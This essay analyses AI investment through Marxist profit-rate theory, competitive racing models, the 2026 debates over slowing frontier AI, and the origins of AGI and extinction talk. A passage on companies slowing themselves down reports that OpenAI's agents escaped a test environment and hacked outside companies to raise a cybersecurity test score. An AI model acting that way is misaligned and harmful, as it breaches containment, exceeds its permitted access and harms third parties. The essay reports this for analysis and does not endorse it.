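According to Roberts, they found that the first part, profit's share of output, rose by about 0.25% a year between 1960 and 2019, while the second, output per unit of capital, fell by 0.8% a year. The rate of profit therefore fell by about 0.5% a year, enough to bring a rate of 10% down to about 7.4% over the period. Marx expected this combination, in which the effect of more equipment outweighs that of a larger share for owners.

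The long-run fall in profitability is reasonably well supported, but most of it happened before 1980. An exchange of letters in the socialist magazine Cosmonaut concerns what happened afterwards. *Truth From Facts* (2026) points out that American profitability in 2019 was about 15%, close to its 1997 peak, and concludes that falling profits cannot explain the speculation of recent years. *Defense of Crisis Theory* (2026) replies that bailouts, tax cuts and debt have propped profits up, and that a delayed crisis will be deeper when it comes. The reply may be correct about the bailouts, but if both high and low profits are taken as signs of crisis, no profit figure could count against the theory.

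The most recent figures fit poorly with the simple version of the thesis, because the AI boom took off while profits were recovering. Roberts reports in *Global profits* that corporate profits in five major economies grew by 3.9% a year in the 2010s and 7.7% a year in the first half of the 2020s. In the American industries he considers productive, the rate of profit fell until 2020 and has risen since.

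### Okishio's theorem

Even where the rate of profit has fallen, machinery may not be the cause. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio published a theorem that many economists regard as a refutation of Marx's law. It holds that if firms adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and the real wage (the goods an hour's pay buys) stays the same, the general rate of profit cannot fall once all firms have adopted those methods.

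For example, in an economy that produces only corn, farmers advance corn as seed and as wages of one bushel an hour. Each method produces 100 bushels.

| Method | Seed | Hours of work | Wages | Total cost | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| New | 60 | 15 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 33% |

The new method uses more seed and much less labour. Constant capital rises from the same size as the wage bill to four times as large, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit goes up because of relative surplus-value. If we count the labour that went into the seed, a bushel takes 40 minutes of work under the old method and 22½ minutes under the new one. The hourly wage stays at one bushel, so workers spend less of each hour covering their wage.

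Marx reasoned that machinery can grow without limit while the working day cannot. Okishio replied that firms will not buy machinery that raises their costs. A method that needed 85 bushels of seed would cost more than the old one even if it used no labour, so no farmer would adopt it.

One of several Marxist replies is that real wages do rise. If pay in the example rose to 1⅓ bushels an hour, the new method would cost 80 bushels and the profit rate would return to 25%. Any further wage increase would push it lower. But higher wages would then be causing the fall. A contributor to OPE-L, an economists' mailing list, quotes the economist John Roemer on this point. Roemer accepted that the rate can fall and denied only that innovation alone could lower it.

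Andrew Kliman and Alan Freeman argue against the theorem by allowing prices to change between the start of production and the sale. Suppose corn costs £1 a bushel when farmers advance their 75 bushels, but the new method lowers the price to 80p by the time they sell the harvest. They spend £75 and receive £80, so their rate of profit is 6.7% in money, although it is still 33% in corn. Freeman and Kliman maintain that two of their main opponents, David Laibman and Duncan Foley, conceded that the rate can fall in such cases. However, Weekly Worker's *Stuck in the neoclassical world* reports that most Marxist economists reject their approach. The low rate lasts only as long as prices keep falling. If corn stays at 80p, next year's farmers will spend £60, receive £80 and earn the full 33%.

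In *Reply to Duncan (Okishio Theorem)*, Kliman discusses Foley's suggestion that the Okishio theorem is about the "prospective" return on a new investment. Kliman objects that, on this reading, the theorem shows only that capitalists will not expect a lower return, whatever they actually receive. An AI company's actual return can fall below the return it expected. It might buy a chip for $30,000 and find a year later that a $15,000 chip does the same work. The rent it can charge for its chip then falls, and it may never recover its money, while a newcomer using the cheaper chip makes a good profit.

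The theorem also rests on narrow assumptions. The critique *The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary* lists them, including that each industry makes a single product and that the rate of profit starts out equal everywhere. In 1981, Neri Salvadori published an example in which the rate of profit falls while the real wage stays constant. *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit* (2025) continues the debate over machinery that lasts for many years.

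The exceptions show that the rate of profit can fall, but not that mechanisation generally makes it fall. Timcke's conclusion that AI will deepen the crisis therefore does not follow from the amount of machinery AI uses. If AI cuts costs across the economy and wages do not keep up, the general rate of profit could rise. Roberts, who defends Marx's law, also thinks AI might revive capitalism after a slump.

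### What the spending has to earn

A year's spending on data centres has to bring in enough to replace the money and pay a return on it. If *K* is the amount spent, *r* the return and *n* the number of years the equipment lasts, the yearly cash it must earn after running costs is

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

This example uses spending of $700 billion, close to what the four companies came to plan for 2026, and a return of 10%. Electricity, staff and other running costs are assumed to take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue.

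| Life of the equipment | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $282 billion | $469 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion | $308 billion |
| 10 years | $114 billion | $190 billion |

How long the equipment lasts matters most, and nobody is sure of it. Buildings last for decades, but chips may become obsolete within a few years. These sums also cover only one year's spending. If the companies spent $700 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually need about $1.5 trillion a year from it. Roberts (2026) estimates in *Just one big trade* that a group of companies whose revenue is now about $1.5 trillion would need an extra $2–5 trillion a year to earn a 10% return.

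AI revenue is far below this but has grown very quickly. Timcke's article shows Anthropic's annual revenue rising from $5 billion in 2025 to a rate of $47 billion by mid-2026. Benjamin Todd, who scored a set of AI forecasts in October 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic together at $100 billion a year by July, about a third of the $308 billion in the five-year case. The cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising, but adding every company's sales together would count some money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic pays Amazon 50 cents of it for computing, the two companies' sales add up to $1.50, but the customer has paid only one dollar.

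This growth counts against the more confident predictions of failure. Timcke suggests that AI companies may face permanent barriers to profitability, and in *Russell's Teapot* the economist Servaas Storm argues that their business models will probably never make a profit. Roberts reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still making losses in June 2026, but a shortage of customers no longer looks like the main problem. Investors' expectations have grown even faster than sales. By Timcke's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and mid-2026, to about $965 billion, while its revenue rose about ninefold.

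The source of the money has also changed. Roberts says the large technology companies at first paid for AI mostly out of their own profits. At least for the early years, this does not fit the claim in *The Fetishism of AI* that credit made the expansion possible. The companies have since turned to borrowing, selling shares and investing in one another. In a simple version of this "circular financing", Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, Nvidia buys a $10 billion stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI rents $10 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia and Microsoft each record $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything.

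Other arrangements keep debts off a company's books. New Left Review describes a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana that will belong to a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl. Bondholders provide most of the money, and Meta mainly commits to a long lease. Smaller companies take greater risks. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, expected revenue of about $5 billion in 2025 and had $14 billion of debt and $39.1 billion in future leases, against orders worth $56 billion. By October 2026 even Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than they took in. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow, but not indefinitely without outside money.

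### Profits from the boom itself

Many of the rising profits come from the boom itself, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea that low profits caused it. Suppose Nvidia makes chips for $20 billion and sells them to Microsoft for $50 billion. Nvidia records a $30 billion profit at once, while Microsoft spreads its cost over five years at $10 billion a year. In the first year their combined profits rise by $20 billion, even if Microsoft has no customers for the chips yet. If Microsoft then stops buying chips, Nvidia no longer earns this profit, but Microsoft still records the $10 billion cost each year until the five years are over.

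This effect is probably large. Roberts cites an estimate by Brian Green that Nvidia and the biggest cloud companies accounted for about 80% of the recent increase in American non-financial profits. Rising share values also add to reported earnings. An analysis quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026) found $69.2 billion of non-operating income, mostly paper gains, at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2026. It estimated that these gains raised the quarterly earnings of S&P 500 companies by about 12%. A defender of the low-profit thesis can therefore argue that the rest of the economy is still weak, and Roberts reports that investment outside technology fell by 1.6% a year over three years.

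Labour's falling share of income, however, fits Baran and Sweezy's idea of a surplus that needs outlets better than it fits a general shortage of profit. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Roberts thinks this decline explains the recovery in profits, while the investor Ruchir Sharma credits government deficits. Either way, owners are receiving an unusually large part of what the economy produces.

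AI has probably not caused much of this shift so far, so if it is going to raise profits throughout the economy, most of the rise is still to come. Executives in a survey that Roberts cites reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years, though they expected to cut staff by about 0.7% over the next three. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a respectable increase but at the low end of the range for the past two years.

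### Would investors have paid for AI anyway?

A simpler explanation, which fits the timing better, is that investors expect AI to produce things people will buy. In most of the series above, profitability had been well below its 1960s level for decades, but spending took off only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed there was a mass market. Borrowing was cheapest in the 2010s, when AI investment was still modest. The AI boom accelerated in 2023 even though the US central bank had raised its interest rate above 5%, which let investors earn a decent return safely elsewhere.

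But the expectation of useful products does not fully explain the scale of the boom or investors' willingness to fund years of losses. Surplus capital may help explain why so much money was available, while progress in AI explains why it went into data centres instead of property or cryptocurrency. The two explanations predict different outcomes in some circumstances.

| Circumstances | If a lack of other outlets drives the boom | If expected products drive the boom |
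|---|---|---|
| Returns elsewhere recover and AI sales keep growing | Money moves out of AI | Money stays in AI |
| AI sales stall and returns elsewhere stay low | Money stays, or moves to another speculation | Companies cut their AI spending |
| Firms differ in how profitable their existing business is | Those with the poorest outlets invest most | Those best placed to build and sell AI invest most |

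Only the last row can be checked now, and the evidence favours the plainer explanation, though not decisively. The biggest spenders are highly profitable companies with computing businesses and many customers. A supporter of Baran and Sweezy could answer that these companies also have the largest surpluses to invest.

Falling share prices do not settle the question either. In December 2025 Oracle and CoreWeave shares fell on a scale that Fortune compared to 2000 and 2008, but the S&P 500 fell only 0.16% on the day in question. The falls of autumn 2026 were broader. The Next Web reported that on 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Investors would sell if they stopped believing a speculative story, but also if they still expected useful products and thought they had paid too much. Spending over the following years will be more informative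 than the falls.

A crash would do serious damage. Roberts notes that technology investment accounted for 93% of American economic growth in the year to March 2026, although companies imported much of the equipment. He also cites Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who estimated that a fall in share prices like the one after 2000 would wipe out $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion abroad.

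A bursting bubble would not show that AI had failed. Investors lost fortunes on railways and internet companies, but people kept using trains and the internet. Roberts expects the AI bubble to burst before the technology delivers higher profits and productivity, but he does not rule out that it eventually will. Share prices can also fall because investors fear that AI will work too well. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes a market dip in February 2026 that investors blamed partly on a fictional scenario in which capable AI agents replace so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Successful AI could also disappoint investors if competition between equally good systems pushes down the price of using them.

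## Does competition force companies and states to race?

Some companies spend heavily on AI, whatever return they expect, because they fear falling behind rivals. This pressure is central to Marx's theory. An owner who would prefer to go slowly or spend more on safety cannot do so for long, because less careful competitors will take the customers. Many writers on AI safety describe a similar trap but disagree with Marxists about its cause. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said they were caught in this trap and asked governments for help.

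### From twelve pence to nine

Marx illustrates the pressure in the chapter of *Capital* on relative surplus-value. Workers make 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each article takes 6 pence of materials and an hour of labour, which adds another 6 pence, so it sells for 12 pence. One employer finds a way to make 24 a day. Each article made this way takes half an hour of labour, which adds only 3 pence, so its value is 9 pence. The market price is still 12 pence because most producers use the old method, but this employer has twice as many articles to sell and cuts the price to 10 pence to find buyers.

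The table shows a day's results in pence. Marx does not work out the rows for producers who keep the old method, but they follow from his numbers.

| Producer | Price | Articles | Sales | Materials | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, old method | 12 | 12 | 144 | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Innovator | 10 | 24 | 240 | 144 | 60 | 36 |
| Rival who keeps the old method | 10 | 12 | 120 | 72 | 60 | −12 |
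| Everyone, new method | 9 | 24 | 216 | 144 | 60 | 12 |
| Last producer with the old method | 9 | 12 | 108 | 72 | 60 | −24 |

The innovator's surplus triples, while a rival who matches the new price with the old method loses money every day. The others have to adopt the new method or close. Once they have all adopted it, the price falls to 9 pence and the surplus returns to 12, although everyone now produces twice as much. Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". Since better methods usually require new equipment, the pressure also leads to competitive accumulation, in which each firm has to reinvest its profits or be undercut by rivals who do.

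No one designs or enforces this law. communist.red's *Marx's Capital chapters 12-14*, a present-day Marxist commentary, explains that competition arises from what individual capitalists do, yet acts on them as an outside force. Marx thought the underlying drive was capital's need to expand, which individual owners feel through competition. He compared competition to the apparent motion of the planets, which makes sense only to someone who knows their real motion.

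### Models and chips that lose their lead

AI prices have followed a similar course. In late 2024 OpenAI charged developers $60 for a million tokens of output from o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests, for $2.19 per million. Eleven days later OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, for $4.40. DeepSeek took about four months to catch up with o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September.

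Unlike Marx's producers, AI companies can also escape a price war by releasing a better product. The newest models can therefore stay expensive while the price of any given level of ability falls. This strengthens the pressure to develop new models, because a company that stops is left selling older ones at falling prices.

In the chapter of *Capital* on machinery, Marx uses the term "moral depreciation" for the value a machine loses when a better or cheaper one appears. The owner of a new machine therefore has a reason to run it day and night, to recover its cost before that happens.

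AI chips are a clear example. Since 2024, Nvidia has aimed to release a new generation every year instead of every two years. Renting an H100, its leading AI chip of 2022, cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and between $2 and $3 in 2025. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, but Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. When computing power is scarce, companies can keep making money from old chips even after a new generation comes out.

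A trained model is also expensive equipment that can lose its value when a rival catches up. A delay that would ruin one company acting alone may cost it very little if its rivals have to delay too. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it twelve months later. The company gains $200 million. If it holds the finished model back for three months of safety tests while the rival carries on, it has only nine months of earnings and loses $100 million. If both companies have to wait three months, it still has twelve months of earnings and gains the same $200 million three months later.

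### The same trap in AI-safety writing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models such a race mathematically. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

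Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can accept defeat and expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its expected payoff. The follower will accept defeat only if

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up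 to win.

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the trap more broadly in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the god who stands for a monstrous civilisation in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. Then one owner switches off the filter and earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others are tempted to do the same, and if they all do, every farm earns nothing again.

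Alexander finds this pattern in capitalism, but also in arms races and biological evolution. Governments can stop particular cases by enforcing rules. But he thinks that in the long run, only a superintelligence with human values could end such traps altogether. This solution is awkward for AI, because someone would have to build that superintelligence safely while still racing.

A Marxist would say that the fish farmers are trapped because the lake's farms belong to a thousand owners who each depend on their own profit. A single public owner would run the filters, since all the damage would fall on its own farms. People who blame a failure of coordination reply that an inspector with the power to fine farmers would have the same effect and leave the farms in private hands. The Marxist solution is common ownership and planning, while the race models imply that enforceable agreements, fewer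 competitors and ways to share the winner's gains would help.

Marx's own history of factory law partly supports the inspectors. He records in *Capital* that 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit child labour. They disliked the existing conditions but said no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Parliament did restrict working hours, and the factories remained private. Marx noted that employers responded to shorter hours by speeding up the machines and making people work harder. From this history, one would expect that governments could regulate AI under private ownership, but that companies would then compete in whatever ways the rules left open.

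### Military competition and the case of China

Later Marxists extended the argument from firms to states. The Russian revolutionary Nikolai Bukharin argued in *Imperialism and World Economy*, written in 1915, that large firms, banks and governments were merging into national blocs that competed with armies as well as prices. Karl Kautsky, the most influential German Marxist of the time, had suggested a year earlier that the great powers might form a peaceful cartel. Lenin replied that any such agreement reflects how strong each country is when it signs. Because countries grow at different speeds, he argued, those that grow faster will soon demand better terms.

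In *Imperialism and Global Political Economy* (2009), Alex Callinicos distinguishes economic competition among firms from geopolitical competition among states. He thinks the two became closely connected in the nineteenth century, when armies began to depend on railways and industrially made weapons. Because he still treats them as distinct, his theory allows for governments acting against their own companies. For instance, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, although Nvidia lost business and opposed the policy. A theory in which governments simply do what the biggest companies want cannot easily explain this policy.

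In *Clash of Empires* (2022), the sociologist Ho-fung Hung gives commercial rivalry a larger role. American companies lobbied for good relations with China in the 1990s because they wanted its workers and customers. Many became less willing to do so once state-backed Chinese firms began to take their markets. On this account, Washington's military worries about China had other causes, but economic competition removed a powerful group that had restrained them.

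China is a hard case because its government directs companies much more than the American government does. Chinese companies still compete. When DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own by 97% within weeks, and Baidu made two of its models free. But the state can restrain them. In November 2020, regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2025, the government campaigned against destructive price wars, which Chinese people call "involution". Beijing could probably slow a race among Chinese AI companies, but it has much less control over the race with the United States.

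The Soviet Union is an even harder case for the view that private ownership causes races. It abolished private ownership of industry and still competed with the United States in nuclear weapons and missiles. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, answered that the Soviet Union was "state capitalist", in effect one enormous firm that competed with the West through arms instead of prices. This is coherent, but it means that separate powers that threaten each other are enough to cause a race, even without private owners, which is close to what Armstrong and Alexander believe. Nationalising AI companies in one country would therefore not end the race between countries, and it could make governments more hostile to each other if they came to regard every advance in AI as a military one.

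### Can the companies slow themselves down?

Events in the second half of 2026 offered an unusually direct test of whether competition forces companies to race. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. The title refers to a situation in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop.

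A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. Marxists could welcome this as workers at rival firms acting together. But senior executives signed too, and the letter did not threaten to stop work or ask for a change in who owns the companies.

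Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, and warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries and then negotiating with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

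However, they could not simply agree on one. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. The law helps to keep the companies in the race. This fits Marx's view that competition compels companies to act as they do, but a legislature could change the law without taking over any company.

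The government's first response was a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

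Amodei's more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI and control the overall pace of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

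On the same day, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The company wants the race to continue under a limit that rises as developers show their safeguards work. Marx's history of the factory suggests that if the limit applies to one measure of ability, companies will likely have a strong reason to improve the abilities it leaves out.

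The steps Anthropic took on its own are a good indication of how strong the pressure was. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommended for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to Anthropic's need to balance safety with investors' demands for new models. Amodei said the wait might become longer. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

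Both the Marxist theory and the race models predict this. A company ahead of its rivals can take some extra safety precautions, but not as many as it would accept if every company had to do the same. The case also shows that competition leaves company leaders some choice. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

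Founders who act from conviction complicate the Marxist account further. Amodei writes that he joined the field because he hoped AI would help cure disease, and that he later helped found Anthropic to make the whole industry safer. Marx's theory concerns what such people must do to stay in business, whatever they believe, but their beliefs affect who joins the race. A group that founds a company because it does not trust the existing ones to be careful also adds another competitor, which in Armstrong's model can make everyone less safe. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

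He also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. This is a fair objection to any theory in which competition always lowers standards, since companies compete for skilled workers as well as customers. But this pressure works only while those workers are scarce enough to choose between employers. If AI takes over much of AI research, companies will have less reason to care what those workers prefer, at a time when the technology is becoming more dangerous.

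### Regulatory capture and the question of monopoly

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. As VandeHei and Allen report, Sacks argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Rules that cost $20 million a year, for example, would take about 0.04% of the revenue of a company that brings in $47 billion, but two-thirds of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $30 million.

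Whether this happens depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his concern that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. He has a point about fixed thresholds. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching 10²⁵ takes about 7 million hours of chip time. That costs $14 million at $2 an hour, and better chips will make it cheaper. But lawmakers can avoid the problem by adding a revenue threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

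*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Sacks's alternative, in which the companies slow down without asking for anything in return and courts hold them liable for harm. Asking each company to slow down on its own ignores the competitive trap. Liability is a better answer, because it makes carelessness more expensive for every company at once. But it works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns and there might be no court left to hear the case.

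Anthropic nevertheless has a clear commercial interest in its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial incentives but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Willison, Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. In Marx's example, the innovator earns extra profit only until competitors catch up, and distillation lets them catch up sooner. Stopping it would protect Anthropic's profits as well as keep dangerous abilities from spreading. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it, so the charge of regulatory capture justifies examining the plan's details but is not enough to reject it.

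Marxist accounts often describe AI as a monopoly but explain its rapid growth by competition. These claims are in tension, because a company with a true monopoly has no rival to undercut it and could take its time. Baran and Sweezy's followers expect giant firms to avoid price wars, but the price cuts after DeepSeek's releases look like one. The economist Anwar Shaikh's argument in *Capitalism* (2016) that big firms compete more fiercely than small ones because they have more money to spend on competing offers one resolution. A simpler answer is that a few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, while model sellers have had to keep lowering prices or release better models.

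In Armstrong's model, a team with no rivals has no reason to reduce safety. Rules that drove out smaller companies might therefore slow the race, but they would leave more power with the few that remained. Marxists can consistently oppose both private monopoly and private competition, but until common ownership is available they still have to decide which is more dangerous.

### The talks between the United States and China

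A law in one country could not free companies from the race if their government feared losing to another country. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that Trump opposed stricter safety rules because they might give China an advantage. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could change this in January, although Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist any bill.

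LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* shows that two parts of Amodei's China policy are in tension. He wants to hold China back through export controls on chips, action against distillation and better security at American companies. He also wants an agreement with China that bans certain dangerous uses, requires testing before release and limits the speed at which AI improves AI. LawAI proposes trading the restrictions for the agreement.

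Under the formula from Armstrong's model, export controls can reduce safety even if they increase the leading country's lead, because they can also increase enmity. To take invented numbers, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, which allows a safety level of 0.5. If export controls increase the lead to 0.3 but double enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.375. Controls that increased the lead without causing much resentment would raise the safety level, so a government needs to consider both effects.

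The two governments have made some progress. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

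Lenin would have expected any deal to last only until one side thought it could do better without it. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 amid American accusations of Russian cheating and concern about China's missiles, which it did not cover. Still, it removed a whole class of weapons for three decades without either side first changing its economic system. An AI agreement that lasted even a few years could give researchers time to make the technology safer. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on little that would slow either of them down, as a limit on training would and a hotline would not.

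## Why, on these accounts, did talk of AGI and extinction spread?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing this risk that year. Competition may explain why the companies kept building what they had warned about, but not why they talked about it so much.

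Critics on the left have several explanations, which they often merge. They say the promise of AGI attracts investment and ends arguments, while the threat of extinction may draw attention away from present harms or make AI companies look like indispensable guardians. They also trace both kinds of talk to an old habit of ranking people by intelligence, or to mistaking the power of owners for the power of machines. These explanations predict different things, so evidence for one may count against another.

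These accounts are all about why talk of AGI and extinction spread, which is a separate question from why anyone first held the idea or whether it is true. For example, a locksmith may hear about burglars from a neighbour and repeat the story because it sells locks, and may still be right that there are burglars.

### Warnings before the investment

People warned about superhuman machines long before anyone could make money from them. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The Marxist critic Suvin (2024) quotes this warning with approval in *I Am Afraid of AI*. Five years after Wiener, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better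 machine, which could then design a still better one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In notes from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

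Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly changed his mind. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon came to believe that a carelessly designed one would be fatal, and the institute began working to prevent that outcome. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience in 2014. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and Microsoft did not invest its first billion dollars in it until 2019.

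AI companies therefore did not invent the fear of extinction to sell their products. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, also traces the idea from Cold War strategists through internet forums to Bostrom. O'Sullivan objects to what happened once executives took it up. The early writers had interests too, since Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations and few people donate to prevent a disaster they consider unlikely. But a small charity's need for donors is a different motive from the one critics attribute to OpenAI.

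The early warnings also helped create the industry. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book a year before he co-founded OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind find funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had paid for much of the early research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, and these examples support its claim.

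### A promise that raises money

The AI Now Institute also gives the fullest account of AGI talk, which it calls a mythology. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a paper on the military dangers of new technology. In the 2000s, researchers adopted it to distinguish their goal from the narrow programs of the time. According to AI Now, companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Its meaning has been flexible, and in one agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI meant AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

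If the promise of AGI raises money by itself, investors should fund AGI companies that have no product, and some have. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion by March 2025, although it had nothing to sell. They were also paying for Sutskever, one of the most successful researchers in the field, but they hoped he would build the superintelligence the company is named after.

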